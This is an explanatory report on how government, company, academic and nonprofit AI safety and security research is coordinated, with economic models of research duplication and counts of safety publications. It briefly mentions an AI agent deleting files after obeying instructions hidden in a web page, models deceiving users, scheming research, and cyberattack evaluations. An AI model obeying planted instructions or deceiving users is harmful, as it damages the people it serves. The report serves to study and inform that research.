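# Coordination between government and corporate AI safety and security research

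## Who does AI safety and security research, and what coordination means

AI companies, government bodies, universities and nonprofit organisations study how to make AI systems safe and how to defend against people who misuse them, mostly without a common plan. Skilled staff, computing power and access to the best models are scarce, so two teams working on the same question can leave another question unstudied. Coordination means any arrangement through which one group takes account of another's work when deciding what to study, how to study it, or whom to tell.

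### Safety, security and capability research

Safety research is work to find, prevent or reduce unintended or harmful behaviour in AI systems. Checking whether a model deceives its users is one example. Defensive security research is work to protect AI systems, or other systems and people, against attackers, including those who use AI. It includes stopping thieves from copying a model and patching a hospital's network before someone uses a model to break into it. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Much of the research in all three areas concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time.

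These categories overlap, and training on human ratings is probably the best-known example. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. Models trained this way give fewer abusive or dangerous replies. They also follow instructions much better, which helped greatly in turning language models into products. The number of safety papers therefore depends on whether work on this method is counted.

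Safety and security also overlap. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) deletes a company's files. This is a safety problem if the agent misread its instructions, and a security problem if it followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in a web page. The same monitoring software might catch both. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has published a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. Because it covers only attacks, it leaves out cases where an agent misreads its instructions.

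### From voluntary commitments to government institutes

Formal coordination began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included security testing, partly by independent experts, and sharing information about risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academia, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023). By November both Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test frontier models. The Stanford philosopher Reich, who worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that its main purpose was to design and run the tests the companies had agreed to. Ten members, including the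 European Union, launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. In early 2025 Britain's institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI), a change Reich considered branding. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Carvao (2025) argued that this renaming marked a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI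 as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The same day he published a new voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

### The four groups

Five resources matter most for this research, and no group has all of them. The table shows which groups usually have each one, though every row has exceptions.

| Group | Model access | Computing power | Classified threat information | Independence from AI companies | Time |
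|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Complete, for their own models | The most | Only what governments pass on | None | Short, because of release dates |
| Government bodies | By agreement with each company | Some | Yes, through security agencies | Yes | Often only weeks before a release |
| Universities | Usually the public version | Little | Rarely | Mostly | Years |
| Nonprofits | The public version, or more by invitation | Little | Rarely | Mostly, though they rely on funders | As long as the grants last |

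Companies can examine a model while it is still in training and run it at a scale that nobody else can afford, but they cannot judge their own products impartially. Reich harshly criticized company red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. He said each company invents its own version, with no common standard. He also thought that companies welcome outside testers out of self-interest. A company with government test results can say that it is "not grading our own homework", and it may be in a stronger position if somebody sues after a disaster. Reich had no part in negotiating the 2023 commitments, so his account of companies' motives is an informed guess.

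The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. CAISSI belongs to NIST and is much smaller, with about an eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. That coordination is valuable because the agencies may know what real attackers are attempting, which companies and academics mostly do not. The mandate also bears on Carvao's argument. Testing for national security risks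 was already the core of the job in Reich's time, but the international purpose has changed a good deal since the renaming. Reich described a third line of work in spreading safety practices at home and abroad, whereas NIST now has CAISSI assess rival countries' AI systems and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Universities work on the longest timescales, and they supply the other groups with tests and people. Carnegie Mellon University developed one of the benchmarks that AISI and CAISI used in the example below. In 2024 NIST awarded the university $6 million for a joint centre on testing AI. Stanford paid Reich's salary while he worked full-time for the US government, an arrangement that American law allows.

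Nonprofits include FAR.AI, a research group that hosted Reich's talk, and OpenMined, with which CAISI signed a research and development agreement. They are independent of the companies but depend on philanthropy. Reich asked his hosts whether the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded them, learned that it did, and remarked that this was a safe guess for AI safety organisations in that part of California. If many organisations rely on one funder, its priorities can steer all of them. This helps them avoid duplicating each other's work, but a topic the funder overlooks may receive no attention from nonprofits.

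### Two teams and one model

An evaluation from July 2026 helps to separate four terms that discussions of coordination often run together. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its ability to attack computer systems. As CAISI (2026) reported, the two institutes ran two main tests:

- ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark, presents a model with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets from reaching the faulty code towards running commands of its own choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest cyber model with openly downloadable weights. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
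- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes had the same question and worked on it together. Duplication is when two teams unknowingly do the same work and the second effort adds little. That would have happened here if each institute had run the same tests without knowing of the other and the results had agreed.

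If AISI had read CAISI's results and deliberately rerun the tests, that would have been replication, which adds evidence. One success in ten attempts is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and ten more attempts by a second team would narrow that range. CAISI also gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because the estimate used only ExploitBench.

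A gap is an important question that nobody, or almost nobody, is working on. For example, the joint assessment covered only cyberattacks, so if no other team checked whether Kimi K3 helps people make biological weapons, that would be a gap. Confirming a gap is hard because it requires knowing what every other team has done, including teams that do not publish.

Finally, both institutes might do excellent work that never reaches the people who defend corporate networks. They would then be a silo, meaning a group whose results, data or people seldom reach others working on the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it to the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Fortune could not establish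 the reason, though national security may have been one. Even when such secrecy is justified, it can leave outside researchers testing models without knowing what the government tests for.

Outsiders have difficulty telling duplication from replication because both produce two sets of results on one question. The distinction depends on what the teams knew and what the second result added, though government auditors, who look for overlap between public programmes, draw it somewhat differently. Two teams can also study the same topic without doing the same work. OpenAI already had its own selected red-teamers when it let government testers in, but CyberScoop reported that the work with NIST still found two novel vulnerabilities. Access also affects what a test measures. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes tested closed US models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most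 that the models could do. A university team that ran identical tests on the public versions would meet more refusals, so it would be measuring the model and its safeguards together.

### Forms of coordination

Coordination can be loose or tight. The forms below run from weakest to strongest, by how much freedom the participants give up.

1. Exchanging results. Each group chooses its own work and tells the others what it found. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, for instance, the centre described a paper that it published with AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI companies, using data from a public contest to attack AI agents. Groups can exchange tools in the same way: governments, companies and academics use the AI Security Institute's testing software. If groups exchange results only after the work is over, the exchange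 comes too late to prevent duplication, but it does break down silos.

2. Publishing a shared agenda. Several groups agree on which questions are open, and each remains free to ignore the list. The international network of government institutes, which met in Seoul in July 2026 according to the AI Security Institute, has published a set of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. An agenda can point researchers to gaps. It cannot make anyone fill them.

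3. Sharing model access. A company lets outsiders test a model before release, or in a version with fewer restrictions. Trusted access is the term for early or less restricted use of a powerful model by selected defenders or researchers. CAISI signed agreements for testing before and after release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Time is part of access. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump asked for a month with advanced models before their release, where an earlier draft had 90 days, as reported in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A shorter window favours tests that are already built and quick to run.

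4. Funding jointly. Two or more funders pool money and must therefore agree on what is worth paying for. NIST's grant to Carnegie Mellon comes close, with a jointly run centre but a single government funder. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is of a type under which, by US law, the government can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner.

5. Assigning tasks. Somebody with authority decides who does what. Under Order 14409, federal agencies have to harden government systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on AI security, as explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For AI developers, however, the order provides only a voluntary framework, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

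The US government does have more coercive tools. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market through export controls until the company had strengthened their security. But the power to hold back a model does not let officials tell a company's safety team what to study next. Tighter coordination is also not always better, because an authority that assigns each question to only one team prevents replication as well as duplication.

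### Pace, division of work and duplication

Whether the present mixture of loose arrangements is good enough turns on three questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

- Does safety and defensive security research keep pace with AI capabilities? More papers or bigger budgets would not settle this, since what counts is whether the protections work against the models of the day.
- How do the four groups divide the work, and which important questions fall to nobody? An answer needs a map of who studies what, including the research inside companies that outsiders seldom see.
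- How much of the work is duplication? This is likely to be the hardest to measure, because a team that repeats another's unpublished research leaves no trace of the overlap unless one of them later discloses it.

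## Models of research effort: when duplication is wasteful and when it helps

Economists and philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of how much research people do and how they divide it among competing approaches. Most of these models predate modern AI and were developed to study fighter aircraft, patents or chemistry. They still apply to AI safety because they show which facts determine whether a second team on the same problem wastes money.

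### Why companies may do too little safety research

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude others from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. A published method for catching a model that deceives its users fits the definition well, because any number of developers can use it at once and it also makes people who never paid for it safer.

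Suppose the method costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million in accident costs. Together they would save $20 million, so the research is worth doing. But no company will spend $10 million to save $4 million, and each would rather wait for one of the others to pay, which economists call free-riding. Companies underinvest even more if accidents also hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders, since that damage costs the company nothing unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

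Large players are an exception. A company with enough customers to save $12 million by itself would pay for the method, and the other four would benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues make this point about powerful states, which may supply safety for their own reasons, though states acting separately can also speed up a race.

Whether duplication is wasteful also depends on the kind of safety result. Some results are breakthroughs that everybody can use, such as a better way to prove that software behaves as intended, so one success is enough. Other protection is only as strong as the least careful developer. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. In such cases, repetition is not wasteful because every developer has to do much the same work on its own systems.

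### Safety work that pays for itself

Companies pay for a good deal of safety research for ordinary commercial reasons. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that customers prefer products they believe to be safe, and that accidents can damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Training on human ratings, for instance, improved both safety and the product.

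Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, doubted that these incentives were strong enough for AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and developers may misjudge it too. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent against the largest disasters.

Companies therefore have a stronger commercial motive to study some safety questions than others. A company has a strong reason to stop its agent from deleting a customer's files. It has much less reason to study a failure that might appear only in later models, or one that would harm people who aren't its customers. Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, found a similar bias in a model of technology in general, where markets favour research that pays now over alternatives that will become useful later.

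Profit also affects whether companies share their results. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research on reliability tends to improve a model's capabilities, while shutdown mechanisms and incident-handling procedures mostly do not. A company that makes its model more reliable gains an advantage over its rivals and may keep the method secret, which forces them to rediscover it. When safety research is profitable, duplication is therefore a more likely problem than neglect.

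### Two teams and two approaches

Whether a second team on the same problem is wasteful depends mostly on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a funder has two teams and needs one success. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.3.

| Assignment | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Both on A, outcomes independent | 0.75 |
| Both on A, outcomes always the same | 0.50 |
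| One on A and one on B, outcomes independent | 0.65 |

If outcomes are independent, putting both teams on A is better than splitting them, because the probability that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 rather than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the teams on A always succeed or fail together, the second team adds nothing.

Real teams fall somewhere in between. Let r be the probability that a common cause forces the two outcomes on A to match, and let them be independent otherwise. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.75 − 0.25r. The funder should split the teams once r exceeds 0.4, because this chance then falls below the 0.65 that splitting gives. More generally, if B works with probability b, the funder should split the teams when r exceeds 1 − 2b. This threshold is 0.8 if b is 0.1, and zero if B is as likely to work as A.

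In AI safety, r is high when teams share something that could be wrong. Two teams might test their deception detectors on the same open model with the same set of example lies. Both might also assume that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If that assumption is false, both detectors could fail. Using separate models and data lowers r even when the teams use the same method. Relying on one funder may raise r if the funder's views shape what the teams try.

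The example leaves out some important things:

- Cost. A second team on A can reuse the first team's tools, while B may need new ones.
- Links between A and B. If B could work only in cases where A also works, splitting the teams would give a chance of just 0.5.
- The value of checking. A second success counts for nothing in the table, although replication adds evidence. Here r matters again, because teams with the same data and assumptions agree more often and their agreement proves less.
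- Partial results. A failed attempt may show the next team what to avoid, which is a reason to try approaches one after another.

### How many attempts to run at once

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel attempts at the RAND Corporation, as part of its work on Air Force research policy. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out the numerical example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants one successful fighter aircraft and does not know which design is best. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months; otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, with independent outcomes, and then completes the best design. The last column below adds $1 million for each month until completion.

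| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

A second prototype saves money as well as time, because the Air Force is less likely to end up with an expensive design. When the cost of delay is included, three prototypes are best. Nelson warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he had favoured parallel projects when the advance is large, when it is very uncertain which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Safety experiments on small models probably meet the cost condition, but experiments that involve training a frontier model probably do not.

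Scherer objected that Nelson had overlooked the option of building prototypes one at a time. Suppose the Air Force starts a new prototype only when the previous one disappoints, and stops after three. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is better than two simultaneous prototypes only if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. Scherer also thought the cost of delay should reflect the benefits people miss while they wait. For AI safety, this is a strong argument for parallel work on urgent problems, since a protection loses much of its value if it arrives after the models it is meant for.

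The atomic bomb project is Scherer's most famous example. The US government initially backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, and which ones looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the government cancelled the planned plant within a year.

### What competing teams choose

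In Nelson's example the Air Force assigns the work. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked what happens when two competing teams choose their own projects. They assumed that:

- the teams are equally able and choose at the same time;
- society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward;
- similar projects tend to succeed or fail together;
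- unusual projects cost more or, in a version with only success and failure, are less likely to succeed.

They concluded that competitors choose projects that are too similar. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that the rival will succeed if the team fails. Society gains from this insurance, but the team earns nothing for providing it.

Suppose the funder's two teams now compete for a prize worth 1, which they share equally if both succeed. Take the extreme case where two teams on A always get the same outcome. If both stay on A, each can expect 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that moves to B succeeds with probability 0.3, but in half of those cases the other team also succeeds and they share the prize, so it can expect only 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. It therefore stays on A, although moving would have raised the chance of a solution from 0.5 to 0.65.

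Dasgupta and Maskin explicitly set aside independent confirmation of a discovery, so their result is not an argument against replication. Economists also disagree about how general the result is. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society care about correlation for its own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledged that, without the penalty on unusual projects, both competition and good planning would lead the teams to choose projects as different as possible. *The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, presents another model, in which stronger competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. A merger in the same model reduces both duplication and variety, which is a warning against putting all safety research in one organization.

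Crowding can also affect which problems people study. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that in competitive markets, too many resources go into the problems with the highest returns, and they go in too soon. If AI safety works the same way, popular questions will attract duplicated effort while less rewarding ones are neglected.

### How prizes can spread researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher was more optimistic about competition. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and have two methods, only one of which can succeed. In one version, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the limit that the probability approaches as people are added, and k measures how quickly it approaches that limit.

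Suppose there are 20 chemists, with p at 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the other, and k at 0.5. If they all pick the better method, the community succeeds with probability 0.50. By Kitcher's formula, the best split is about 11 to 9, which gives 0.79. If the chemists only want to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it, crowding lowers each chemist's chance of winning, so some switch to the other method. They settle at 13 to 7, which also gives about 0.79, so selfish chemists do much better as a community than high-minded ones who all use the better method.

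Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out while Dasgupta and Maskin's crowd together, partly because Kitcher assumes that his two methods cannot both work. A team that moves to B therefore never has to share the prize with a team on A. In the two-team example, it could expect 0.3 from moving, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by staying. If both methods could work, it could expect only 0.225 from moving, so it would stay.

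Kitcher's community can also get stuck on one method. If an alternative achieves little until enough people use it, nobody gains by switching first. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Companies and large funders could likewise move groups of researchers onto a neglected approach to AI safety.

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first allocates researchers efficiently when a second success brings society little extra benefit. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this argument relies on doubtful assumptions about how well findings replicate, and that the custom discourages people from checking them. The objection seems particularly serious for safety research, where a developer might release a dangerous model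 because of one mistaken result.

Both Kitcher and Strevens assumed that researchers know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed this assumption in a computer simulation. They scattered 500 scientists over a surface of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented difficulty of communication. The scientists chose between an easy and a hard project with equal rewards. When they could see all their colleagues' choices, most worked on the hard project, which needed more people. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easy one, and below 7 units nobody chose the hard one. The exact distances depend on how crowded the surface is, and a simulation cannot show how real scientists behave. Still, the result is probably the best theoretical reason for AI companies to tell others what they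 are working on before they have results.

### Five conditions for cooperation between rivals

Companies that compete may not want to share plans or spend time on safety unless their rivals do the same. Askell and colleagues modelled this as a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, which means developing AI responsibly while still competing on products, or it can cut corners. A company receives a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cuts corners alone, and d if both cut corners. If it thinks that its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

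pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. Cutting corners gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, although both would get 4 by cooperating and only 1 if both cut corners. If customers leave a company that is less careful than its rival, so that c falls to 3, cooperation becomes the better choice whenever p is above 0.5.

Each term in the formula gives one factor that favours cooperation. The events of 2026 allow only a rough test of these factors, because no one has measured the payoffs for real AI companies.

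- High trust (a higher p). Six companies signed the accord of September 2026, but it is voluntary, and signing is cheap. Without the common standard for red-teaming that Reich found missing, a company has little means of checking that its rivals are as careful as they claim. Government tests could help, though not much while the White House keeps its evaluation framework from the public. Trust looks weak.
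- Shared upside (a higher a). This looks stronger, at least for security. Several AI companies published research with the British and American institutes on attacks against AI agents, and better defences would help everyone who sells agents.
- Low exposure (a higher b, so that cooperating alone costs less). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a European rule requiring lead-free solder. Manufacturers could comply without fear of being undercut, because nobody could sell the leaded kind there. Order 14409 offers AI developers no such protection. It is voluntary, so a company that gives the government a month with its model may see a rival release first. Chinese developers such as Moonshot are outside the accord, but Kimi K3 trailed the best US models in the joint cyber tests, which suggests that American companies have some room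 to wait.
- Low advantage (a lower c). The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 made it more costly to release a poorly secured model. They probably did less to discourage neglect of safety problems that officials cannot easily see.
- Shared downside (a lower d). After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up and paid for a body to inspect their plants, as OpenAI recounts. They feared that another accident would hurt them all. The export controls were different. They fell on one company, which may have helped its competitors.

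Conditions in 2026 seem to favor cooperation on security more than on other kinds of safety, because companies face common attackers and the government has shown that it will act. Even on security, goodwill may not be enough, and antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to. Askell and colleagues note that the nuclear inspection body has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear plants that fall short.

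The analysis may be too pessimistic in two respects. It models a game that the companies play only once, whereas real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a rival that breaks its word. It also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but companies have less reason to rush if followers can cheaply copy the leader.

### What the models cannot settle without data

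The most important unknown is r. In the two-team example, teams on A would get the same outcome 50% of the time if they were independent and 70% of the time if r were 0.4. Roughly 50 comparable pairs of teams would give a good chance of telling these apart. The data would also have to include failures, which researchers seldom publish. Dasgupta and Maskin made a similar point about history. People record discoveries that several teams made separately, but rarely the other teams that tried and failed, so the record understates how much effort overlapped. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI made separate discoveries in cryptography in 2026, but those discoveries don't show how many other teams had tried.

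The value of a second result is also unknown. It may be close to zero for a computer-checked proof, and large for an experiment on one model whose result might not carry over to another. Theory cannot establish how much safety teams know about each other's plans, and the results of Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation depended on that kind of knowledge. Publication data can help estimate how many people work on each approach, provided that they publish.

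## Publication counts: how much AI research is about safety

Two counts of how much AI research concerns safety seem inconsistent. Safety made up about 2% of AI articles worldwide from 2018 to 2023, but 8.3% of the papers that two leading conferences accepted in 2026. A third count covers publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### A broad count of research worldwide

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University draws on a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew 312%, to roughly four times as many articles in 2023 as in 2018. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field grew too.

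There were too many articles to read, so ETO trained a classifier, as its *How we define AI safety* explains. Staff labelled a sample by hand. ETO then looked for simple rules, mostly keywords, that predicted the staff's labels, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles and trained the classifier on that set. ETO tested the classifier on held-out articles and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database.

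The definition is very broad. An article counts if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. That includes articles on credit-scoring software that discriminates by race, and on image recognition that fails when the pictures differ from those in training. The German engineering company Robert Bosch has more safety articles than Nvidia, perhaps because of its research on self-driving cars. ETO leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. It also leaves out research that uses AI to detect intruders in computer networks, so the 2% omits a large part of defensive security research.

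ETO has since updated its figures to cover 2019 to 2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The new tables in ETO's *AI safety* don't give a world total, but they list 11,829 safety articles with American authors as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so the safety share is now roughly 3%.

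The difference between the two releases is weak evidence that the share rose, because ETO changed its underlying data between them, including its records of where authors work. In the older release, American authors had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. They had fewer in the newer release, even though its period starts and ends a year later and the field was growing.

Comparisons within the new release are more reliable. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of safety articles grew 66% in the United States and 365% in China, while the number of AI articles of all kinds grew 35% and 119%. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries for which ETO lists both. Safety research accounts for about 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones, close to the 5% and 1% that Semafor reported from ETO's first edition. ETO's counts miss most of the work that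 Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

Semafor also pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. ETO's broad definition pushes its estimate up, though a low one might suit such a funder.

### Papers at three conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, which accept 20 to 30% of submissions. In 2026, a group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It assigned 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, to the safety class.

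| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The three conferences have similar safety shares, so adding NeurIPS 2026 will probably change the last percentage only a little. The 25-fold rise since 2019 is less reliable because it starts from only nine papers. If the model had missed nine more from that year, the rise would be about 12-fold. The fivefold rise since 2023 is much more reliable because it starts from more papers.

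Even so, the gap in absolute numbers has widened. From 2023 to 2026, the yearly number of safety papers rose by 898 and the number of other papers rose by 4,462, with one 2026 conference still to come. Some of the other papers are about fairness and reliability rather than capabilities.

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

| Subdomain | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
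| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Barriers against harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check | 164 |
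| Dangerous capability evaluations | Whether models can do seriously harmful things | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of agents with goals | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
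| Control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI and its risks may develop | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models given a flaw on purpose, for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI and biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 |

Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together make up a third of the papers, and much of that work is both defensive security research and safety research. The topics with the fewest papers are not necessarily research gaps, because researchers may publish on them elsewhere.

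Alignment training is the most debatable entry because it includes training on human ratings. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that papers on that method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became standard practice and people stopped regarding it as a safety topic. Excluding all alignment training would lower the conference share for the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%.

The group also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose full text the group could retrieve. The search covered only the first page and the acknowledgments, and the group estimated that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure by only a percentage point or two. The list itself is a bigger limitation, because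 many of the other 804 papers probably came from university groups with ordinary research grants, and a longer list might have included some of their funders.

An agenda agreed among AI companies, safety nonprofits and their funders would directly reach the researchers who wrote perhaps one in six conference safety papers. Other researchers would have to learn of it and choose to follow it. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. The worry that one funder's views could steer everybody therefore applies more to the nonprofits than to the field as a whole.

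### Why 2% and 8.3% do not conflict

Most of the difference comes from the years covered. The 8.3% is from a year that ETO's data do not yet include. From 2019 to 2023 the conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215 (0.9%) were about safety, below ETO's 2% for nearly the same period. From 2019 to 2024 the conference share was 1.9%, compared with roughly 3% in ETO's update.

The share at the conferences would be expected to be lower, because the conference study defines safety more narrowly than ETO does. ETO counts a paper on racial bias in credit scoring as safety research, but the conference study would class it under ethics and fairness. ETO would also count a paper that explains why a medical system classified a scan as cancer, but the conference study has a separate class for explainability. Both studies would count a paper on detecting deception by a language model.

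The denominators differ as well. ETO divides by all AI research in English, including nearly 200,000 articles that apply AI to medicine, about a tenth of the total. Many of those authors use AI as a tool and have no particular reason to study its safety. The conferences focus on building and understanding AI systems, which should raise their safety share. Their selectiveness could raise or lower it, depending on what reviewers like.

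A worldwide figure for 2026 may take some time. *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2026) notes that Georgetown's data on AI publications are incomplete for recent years because of a lag, and as of April 2026 the series ran only to 2024. The conference share doubled from 2024 to 2026, so the worldwide share is probably now above 3%. It is hard to say how far above, because conference authors may have taken up safety sooner than other authors.

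### What three AI companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) uses the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company. By 2025 the safety share was falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, while it was rising slightly at Google DeepMind and rising at OpenAI.

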